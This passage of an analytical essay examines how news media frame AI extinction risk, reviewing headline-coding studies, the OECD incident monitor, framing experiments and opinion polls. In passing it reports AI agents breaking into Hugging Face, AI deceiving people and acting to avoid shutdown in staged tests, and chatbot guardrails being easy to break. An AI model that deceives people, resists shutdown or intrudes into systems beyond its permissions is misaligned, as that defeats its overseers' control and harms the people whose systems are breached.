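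OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the coding. It first classified articles by whether they described any effect of AI, then summarised the negative effects and assigned each one to a category from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers compared its labels with their own on samples of 300. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for finding effects and 0.90 for categorising the negative ones.

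GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those the researchers could read. The largest categories were socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as inequality, and malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. In the United States, they appeared in 37.3% and 31.1% of articles, respectively. These seem to be percentages of the articles with at least one negative effect, and an article could count towards several categories. The share for socioeconomic and environmental harm was highest in South African outlets, at 44.6%, and lowest in Israeli outlets, at 25.1%. Harm from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much, was the smallest category, at 9.3% overall.

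Extinction has no category of its own. It is grouped with ordinary faults under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for about 20% of the American articles. Allaham and colleagues found that, in this category, left-wing American outlets reported that ChatGPT's guardrails were easy to break, while right-wing outlets focused on AI that might annihilate humanity or take control of civilisation. The category therefore includes both a weakness of a present chatbot and the main fear about superintelligence.

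Other labels also grouped together different political concerns. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing articles included reports of mortgage software rejecting applicants of colour and police arresting a pregnant woman after a faulty face match.

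*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, covers 27 countries over the same period and uses different categories, this time including one for existential risks. Those ranked fifth of six, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. On this evidence, extinction was a minor theme in English-language news about AI up to October 2024.

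### Why the results seem to conflict

Roe and Perkins counted different things from Brause and colleagues, so their studies contradict each other much less than quotations from them might suggest. Someone could cite the first to show that the press is hostile to AI and the second to show that it is too friendly.

| Study | Period | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
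| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | 208 articles | Benefits and costs, including technical failings | 46% mostly benefits, 37% mostly costs |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 – May 2023 | 1,682 headlines | Nine features of wording and topic | Anxiety index up 11% after ChatGPT |
| Roe and Perkins | January – May 2023 | 671 headlines | Main theme | 37% danger, 13% positive capabilities |
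| *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* | November 2020 – February 2024 | 67,091 headlines | Positive or negative wording | 60% positive, 40% negative |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 – October 2024 | 31,252 articles | Negative effects, by type of risk | About 40% reported at least one |

Two studies report a figure of 37%, but for different things. Vicsek and colleagues looked at whole articles and found that AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits in 37% of them, though the drawback was often that AI performed badly. Roe and Perkins found that 37% of headlines warned of trouble ahead.

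The period studied affects the counts because ChatGPT changed both the amount of news and its subject. Counts of headlines and articles can also differ, because a headline has room for only one message, while an article mostly about a product launch can mention a danger in its tenth paragraph. Search terms also affect which articles are counted. Roe and Perkins required a keyword in the headline, and Vicsek and colleagues required AI to be central to the article, but Allaham and colleagues' keywords could bring in an article on elections that mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings).

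Even a single set of headlines can give conflicting results. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* used several programs to score the emotional tone of headlines. Two rated the average headline slightly positive, a third rated it slightly negative, and a fourth, which had no neutral option, classed 40% of the headlines as negative. People who read a random 12,000 of the headlines labelled 1,284 (11%) as likely to cause fear. The preprint defends its gloomy conclusion by arguing that a small share can do great harm, like a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice. Counting headlines can't establish this, because it is a claim about their effect on readers.

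An invented headline shows how two coding schemes can reach opposite results without either making a mistake:

*This AI accountant does your tax return better than a human*

Roe and Perkins would classify a headline by its main theme. Their "positive capabilities" category includes AI that improves on something people already do, and they put the headline about the AI doctor there. The headline about the accountant would surely go there too.

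The headline scores higher on the anxiety index because AI is the grammatical agent and does a human job, because it uses the word "your" (the index treats pronouns as a sign of clickbait), and because it names no person, place or company. Sanguinetti and Palomo also had GPT-4o check whether each headline presents AI as able to make humans obsolete and replace them. GPT-4o would probably answer yes for this one, so the headline would count as anxious.

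Neither scheme requires anyone to check whether the software does tax returns well. If the study behind the headline had found mistakes in a third of the returns, the headline would be false, but both codes would stay the same.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies compares headlines with the papers, speeches or letters they report on, and there may be no study of AI news that does. We therefore don't know what share of AI headlines misrepresent their sources, or whether the errors more often exaggerate the danger or play it down. The BBC's headline about the 2015 open letter and the *Guardian* headline about Apple's puzzles show that both kinds of error happen.

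The studies also don't record whether a headline is about a robot, a present AI system or superintelligence. *Robots vs algorithms* (2022), an automated analysis of how the media frame problems with AI, comes closest. It contrasts robots with algorithms and prophecy with criticism, but dividing robots from algorithms would still group today's chatbots with a future superintelligence, since both are software.

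A team could fill the gap with existing methods. It would need a random sample of headlines, the source behind each one, and two coders to answer the six questions separately for the headline and for the source. Finding the sources would take the most work. A language model could help with the coding, as GPT-4o did for Allaham and colleagues, provided people checked a sample of its answers.

Such a study would also need recent headlines. The newest articles in any of these counts are from October 2024, before the blackmail tests, the breach at Hugging Face and the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. Coverage of extinction may have become a much larger share of AI news since then.

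### How a resignation became a hazard

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists about 19,500 entries, compiled from news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

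The process is almost entirely automatic. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or neither, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If the models label the articles differently, the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD warns users that it does not independently check whether the reports are accurate.

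In September 2026 the monitor listed Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic as a hazard, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*. The entry concerned his resignation and his reasons for it, and no AI system had malfunctioned. According to the AI-written explanation, no harm had occurred, but the "expressed fears and calls for caution indicate a plausible risk of future ...".

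Companies were already developing AI before Coxon resigned, and the monitor added a new entry because Coxon made news by talking about it. The hazard label could still be right, since the OECD's definition covers the race to build superintelligence if that race could plausibly lead to harm. On December 1, 2026, the monitor added another warning, about a possible collapse in asset prices because of advanced AI. If more researchers resign in public, the number of recorded hazards will go up whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

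Heavy coverage could also turn one event into several. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD says that articles published later are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. Entries from before November 2024 came from an older system which, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, had an F1 score of 90% for detecting incidents but only 57% for identifying the type of harm. The OECD is now reclassifying those entries with the newer method.

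The OECD is fairly careful about what its totals mean. It notes on the monitor's main page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), its analysis of 14 themes, includes the necessary qualification "reported by the media" in its title. The AI Incident Database's editors likewise explain that deepfake scams are prominent in their records partly because of their prominence in the news.

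A journalist in a hurry may drop the qualification and write "AI hazards double in a year" when only the number of reported warnings has doubled. The monitor is also a poor check on whether the press exaggerates AI risk, because it is itself based on news reports.

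## What framing changes in readers' beliefs about AI

Counting headlines doesn't measure what readers come to believe. An article about AI can change a reader's attitude, which is how they feel about AI and whether they want more or less of it. It can change their risk estimate, which is how likely and severe they think a harm is. It can also change their comprehension, which here means whether they know which system a warning is about, under what conditions it applies and who gave it.

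Readers' fear of AI, their estimate of the risk and their understanding of which systems a warning refers to can change separately. One reader of the CBS News headline about a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" might understand that Evan Hubinger meant future systems and think his figure is too high, but still feel frightened. Another might accept the figure, apply it to the chatbot on their phone and feel little fear. A poll on fear would detect the first reader's reaction but not the second reader's misunderstanding.

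Headlines about polls can turn a risk estimate into an emotion. In mid-September 2026, three outlets reported what was probably the same Politico poll. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams used the word "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) had the strongest wording, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the article's own summary describes what people believe AI could do. Common Dreams' headline is defensible because "fear" can loosely mean "suspect". The word "terrified" is not defensible, since most people who see a moderate risk in driving are not terrified of cars.

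### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people defined AI in their own words. FrameWorks, an American organisation that studies how to communicate social issues, found four themes in the answers: AI as an imitation of human intelligence, as something people design and program, as a kind of computation, and as a sentient being that acts on its own. Readers may therefore take "AI could kill all humans" to be about a faulty program if they think of AI as computation, or about a revolt if they think of it as a sentient being.

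The FrameWorks Institute found that people see AI as in opposition to humankind and as more independent of humans than it is. They tend to call any exciting new technology AI, but overlook the prediction programs that banks and police forces already use. The research ran between 2022 and 2024, so some participants may have barely used a chatbot.

What people picture when asked about AI may affect their answers to polls. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults. On a question from the polling company Ipsos, half agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most said tools such as ChatGPT, but others said search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic they had never used.

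The answers differed most between people who had thought only about AI's effects on individuals, such as time saved at work, and people who had also thought about its effects on society, such as lost jobs.

| What people had considered | Share of respondents | Agreed that AI has more benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society too | 36% | 31% | 39% |

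Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The survey can't show this, because nobody randomly assigned people to think about individuals or society, and the interview came after the poll question. Someone who already disliked AI may have brought up job losses to justify their answer.

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI and generative AI, the kind that produces text and pictures, would be for society. On a five-level scale, 48.6% chose one of the top two levels for AI, and 40.3% did for generative AI. The survey's description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, the military, law enforcement and systems that work "without human supervision", while its description of generative AI called it "a tool" for making original creations. The gap may therefore reflect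 the descriptions as much as the technologies.

The answer labels may also explain part of the 8-point gap. In the printed tables, the top two levels are "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI, and people choose a mild label more readily than a strong one.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults about two kinds of AI that do not exist yet. They read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which is close to superintelligence. 56% thought that expert-level AI should be developed either never or only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the share was 64%. The difference is smaller than one might expect, given that the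 extinction argument is mainly about superhuman AI. Many people apparently want strict conditions well before AI outperforms everyone.

When a poll question refers only to "AI", the resulting percentage combines answers from people picturing robots, present AI systems and superintelligence. Even people picturing the same system can react to it differently. Anthis and colleagues note that an AI-based social media feed may excite an investor and worry a parent.

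### A definition that calms people for the wrong reason

If people's beliefs about AI depend on what they picture, giving them a definition might help. FrameWorks tested five definitions in its pilot survey. All described AI as a way to process large amounts of data and find patterns or connections in it, and one added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". After reading one of the definitions, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

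Before and after reading, participants also rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is designed to search for patterns in data". Their answers moved in the direction that FrameWorks considered correct. This is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who has just read that AI finds patterns will naturally agree that it searches for patterns. The pilot also lacked a comparison group that read nothing, which FrameWorks included in its later experiments with 7,867 people. In those experiments, explaining the work people do at each stage of AI development made participants less likely to think that AI does not need humans.

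Some participants in focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over, but they seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants people to talk less about takeover and more about biased data, harm to marginalised communities and regulation. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), describes a strategy that "redirects attention away from fear and hype".

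But this reassurance is mistaken, because the extinction argument does not require AI to be conscious. These participants became calmer and probably lowered their risk estimates. If they concluded that only a conscious machine could take over, though, they understood the argument no better than before, and measuring only their attitudes would not have shown this.

FrameWorks' definition of AI as a "computer process that finds patterns in data" corrects a real error, since many people need to hear that a chatbot that writes about its feelings may not have any. It describes roughly how a model learns, but it is less helpful for understanding AI agents. Few readers would guess from it that agents broke into Hugging Face. FrameWorks acknowledges that the definition leaves out technical nuances and warns that it may make AI seem objective and error-free.

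### Articles that stress benefits or risks

The picture experiment with Siri and Skynet used one-sentence frames and found small effects. An experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, used whole articles. They surveyed 3,165 American adults in May 2024, all of whom first read a definition of AI as the ability of computers to "learn and act like humans", almost the opposite of FrameWorks' definition.

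One group then read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalised teaching. Another group read a 405-word text on the same topics with the opposite message, for example that students might stop learning to write. A control group read only the definition. After exclusions, the groups had 829, 877 and 1,330 members respectively.

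The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear effect | +0.21 |
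| Does science solve problems rather than create new ones? | No clear effect | −0.22 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article on the first three questions. The paper gives identical figures for the second and third, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The risks article even reduced trust in science in general. Palm and her colleagues call these effects powerful. The effects are larger than those in most of the experiments with single sentences or changed wording, but each is less than one point on a seven-point scale.

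The study's exclusion rule weakens the comparison between the article groups and the control group. The study removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so only the article groups lost some of their least patient members. This could have affected the results if impatient people also have different views of AI.

The experiment may show persuasion by different facts rather than framing. Someone who learns that AI might harm patients, and then supports it less, has not necessarily been misled. Headlines also give far less information than the experiment's 400-word articles, and readers normally see conflicting headlines over time. Palm and her colleagues deliberately combined several arguments, so they can't tell which arguments mattered. They also did not ask whether readers knew which AI systems the articles described.

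An earlier experiment found much less effect from framing. For her master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions into four versions, which stressed progress, dangers to privacy and ethics, both, or neither. Among the 176 students who completed her questionnaire, the only statistically significant effect was that those who read about both progress and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic.

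That effect may well be due to chance. Obozintsev tested each of 12 outcomes for effects of the progress frame, the danger frame and their interaction. At the usual threshold, those 36 tests would produce about two false positives on average even if the frames had no effect. Her sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. Comparing 88 students with 88 others can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the effect of the one-sentence frames in the picture experiment.

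When asked what they thought of when they heard or read about AI, most students mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Their answers included "Robot monsters" and "How they may take over the world someday". The article they had just read was about software that recognises emotions, so their answers suggest that one article does little to replace the picture of AI people already have.

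### Why extinction came last in a test of messages

Campaigners want to know which risks make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

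Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with extinction. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI.

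The method produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six compelling. The ranking therefore doesn't support the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that messages about existential risk are "ineffective". Testing that claim would have required a group that saw no message and a measure of whether people later signed petitions or contacted politicians. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and one about a chatbot therapist was so unpopular that it considerably lowered the average for mental health.

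The researchers say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They consider extinction a real danger and hope that laws prompted by nearer harms, such as mandatory safety tests, will also reduce that danger. They therefore have a reason to look for the most effective message, but not to play down extinction. A warning's low score in a test of campaign messages is no reason to leave it out of the news, because journalists have a different job from campaigners.

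A poll from the same week shows why researchers should distinguish what motivates people from how likely they think a risk is. YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo between October 23 and 27, according to Android Central. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can apparently consider extinction likely and still find a message about jobs more compelling. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

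The 53% figure also depends on the question, which gave no deadline. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about specific periods. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Attitudes changed between 2023 and 2025, but a question with no deadline would probably have produced a higher figure in either year.

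### Polls before and after September 2026

The warnings by Jacob Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026 reached a very large audience, and several polls followed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

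The best comparison over time comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%. Among conservatives, it hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. There are several reasons not to attribute the liberals' 19-point rise to the headlines about Coxon and Hubinger.

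Concern did not rise steadily between 2023 and 2026. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 43% in a smaller YouGov poll that November and 36% in a late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Comparing only 2023 and 2026 hides this fall and can't show when concern began to rise again.

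Other worries about AI were already growing before September. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 73% to 79% in a year. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that this share rose among adults under 30 from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, though it asked about a longer period. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

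Coxon's resignation was one of many events that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach on September 24. Someone who became more worried after these events may have been responding to what AI had done rather than to how journalists described it.

Headlines alone don't explain why liberals became more concerned but conservatives did not, unless conservatives saw different headlines or trusted them less. AI may instead have become a partisan issue. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In May, YouGov (2026) had found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, so the increase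 from a 9-point gap to a 24-point gap doesn't show that the parties moved further apart.

Even a small change in wording can affect how concerned people say they are. In spring 2026, 41% of people YouGov polled were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In 2023, 46% were concerned about AI alone, even though AI is a technology. The gap in time may explain some of the difference, but naming AI probably also brings a particular danger to mind.

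The question about concern is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could be "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad, while someone who puts it at 20% could feel resigned. In an older YouGov poll, threats to humanity ranked somewhat differently by concern than by likelihood. Frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them (63% against 37%), so unfamiliarity alone can't explain concern.

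Two polls of 1,000 people each can also easily differ by up to about 4 percentage points by chance, simply because different people answered.

Interviewing the same people again is better than comparing separate polls because it can show which individuals changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March, then returned to this panel in June and July. In the first survey, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. If researchers surveyed the panel again after September and had a record of what each person had read, they could check whether readers of certain headlines had changed their views more than others, though any difference could also reflect who chooses to read those headlines.

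None of this would separate the effect of framing from the effect of the news itself. An accurate report that a senior Anthropic scientist puts the chance of human extinction above 10% gives readers a reason to raise their estimates. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different headlines about the same warning to measure the effect of the wording.

### Measuring whether readers understood

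The experiments and surveys on AI in this table measured attitudes much more thoroughly than comprehension.

| Study | Attitude | Risk estimate | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Support for AI and regulation | Expected effects; benefits against risks | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling messages | Not measured | Not measured |
| Obozintsev | Hope, worry and other feelings | How safe AI is | An open question about AI in general |
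| FrameWorks Institute | Support for policies | Not measured separately | Statements about AI in general |
| Bryson Gillette | Support for developing advanced AI | Likelihood of serious harm | A quiz on what AI can already do |

Bryson Gillette's quiz comes closest to a test of knowledge. It had 16 questions, and 24% of adults got at least 12 right. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Among people with high scores, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores.

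The quiz doesn't prove that knowledge makes people worry, because some of its correct answers are themselves worrying. It also doesn't account for conditions, such as the staged tests that produced the best-known evidence that AI can resist being shut down. Most importantly, someone could answer every question correctly and still misread a headline, because knowing about AI doesn't guarantee understanding a particular warning.

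Hou and colleagues asked comprehension questions about their articles on AI, but used them to exclude inattentive readers, not to compare wordings. The experiments on misleading headlines about burglary and wine measured what readers learned, and researchers could apply the same method to warnings about AI.

For example, researchers could give participants the same article about Hubinger's warning, randomly assigning half of them the original CBS News headline and half the rewritten version, which specifies "future AI" and "by 2036". Participants would then say whether the warning was mainly about AI systems that people use now or about more capable future systems. "Both equally" and "don't know" should also be options. With only two answers, about half of those who guessed would be right, so a score of 50% could mean that nobody had understood.

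Suppose that 50% answer correctly with the original headline and 60% with the new one. The number of readers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. A slightly more exact formula gives 388 readers per group, or about 780 in total, which is about a quarter of the number Palm and her colleagues surveyed. Detecting a rise of 5 points, from 50% to 55%, would take about 1,560 readers per group.

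The researchers should also ask how likely readers think extinction is and how worried they feel. If the clearer headline helped readers understand the story but left them just as worried, editors could add the word "future" without making the story less gripping. If it made readers less worried, some of the alarm caused by the original headline would have come from a misunderstanding.

The result from one pair of headlines might depend on this particular warning, so the researchers should repeat the test with headlines that play AI down. For the *Guardian* headline about puzzles "a child can do", they could ask readers whether Apple's researchers found that AI fails at such puzzles in general, or that certain models fail at the harder versions.

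## Do extinction headlines distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

Some critics object to extinction headlines even when they are accurate. One argument is that the headlines draw attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Another is that the warnings work as advertising for AI companies and so deserve little trust, though a warning that benefits a company can still be true. Critics often combine the two arguments, but evidence for one does little to support the other, since even a sincere warning can distract people.

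### The distraction argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Readers, journalists and lawmakers can deal with only a few AI problems at a time.
2. Headlines about extinction take up much of their attention.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would, and people do less about them.

Hanna and Bender's *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, in *Scientific American*, argues that talk of hypothetical AI harms distracts from real ones. The magazine had published the article online in August 2023 as *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, with a subtitle that contrasted research on real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". A 2023 *Nature* editorial likewise urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

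In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker points out that most people in the tech industry need not worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a bank loan. Extinction would kill them too, so if they have a large say in which dangers the public discusses, harms that fall on other people may go unmentioned.

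The argument can hold even if executives are sincere. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) sets aside what they believe and calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also finds the timing suspicious, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and supporting bans on AI in classrooms.

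Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, raises a different worry, accusing President Trump of deliberately lumping extinction warnings together with complaints about pollution and lost work. If Bode is right, a warning that sounds absurd could discredit reasonable complaints, even among people with enough attention for both.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replies to the *Nature* editorial that people can care about both kinds of risk. Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Price accepts that time and money are finite. His principle gives a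 reason to study extinction risk, but an editor can't use it to decide how many of the week's headlines should be about that risk.

### Five headlines, 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

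In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risks, with their opening lines. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

Participants in the first experiment rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

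The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and some would look true by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
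| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
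| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It did not consistently change what they thought of present harms. Six of the seven results for those harms went up, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, but only one rise was statistically significant after the adjustment.

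The exception is the second experiment, in which the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. Distraction would be expected to produce such a fall, and the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall and, judging from its p-value, is hard to reconcile with one of more than about 0.2 points. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the change in method may have mattered. In the second experiment, each person rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, while in the third they rated all of them. Also, half the participants in the second experiment were British.

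In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because human extinction would be far worse than a rise in misinformation. Perhaps many people rated both near the top of the scale, or people understood "impact" in different ways. Either would make the impact ratings a poor way to detect distraction.

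The paper's title is stronger than its results justify, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction but didn't show that none occurs. An accurate title would be "Five headlines about AI extinction don't reliably reduce concern about present harms." Still, the experiments are the best evidence available, and they count against the idea that readers who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias.

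### What the experiments leave open

The rating scales let participants give both kinds of risk the highest score, but someone with ten minutes to read the news or one vote to cast has to prioritize. The first two experiments also included a ranking and a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

Participants also saw the five headlines in a single sitting, so the results don't show how months of extinction stories would affect readers. They might grow tired of all news about AI, or become more alert to every kind of risk.

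The experiments also don't apply to newsrooms, where the competition is most direct. A reporter who spends a week on Jacob Coxon's resignation can't spend it investigating a bank's loan software. Researchers could measure this by counting the stories about present harms that the same outlets published before and after he resigned. There was little sign of a problem up to October 2024, because extinction was only a minor theme in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country count. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that much of the backlash against AI before Coxon's post was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. People had evidently noticed these present harms despite years of warnings about extinction.

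Swoboda and colleagues give the fullest assessment of the distraction argument as it applies to law and funding, and they found it largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving funding.

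One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Its evidence also shows only that present harms continued to receive attention. The distraction argument is that they would have received more without the talk of extinction, which nobody can observe directly. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so an organisation with a fixed budget may have to choose between the two.

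The reaction in Washington in September 2026 does not clearly support either side. According to Axios, Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", which would not help someone refused a loan by biased software. But Senator Bernie Sanders, who convened a briefing on AI's dangers, had already proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres. For him, at least, concern about superintelligence had not displaced concern about data centres. Bode complained later that month that nothing had changed and no regulation in the public interest had passed, though two weeks is very little time to pass a law.

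### The marketing argument

The second argument also has three steps:

1. AI companies gain money or influence when people believe their products could become powerful enough to end humanity.
2. Journalists repeat the companies' accounts without checking them properly.
3. Readers should therefore discount the warnings.

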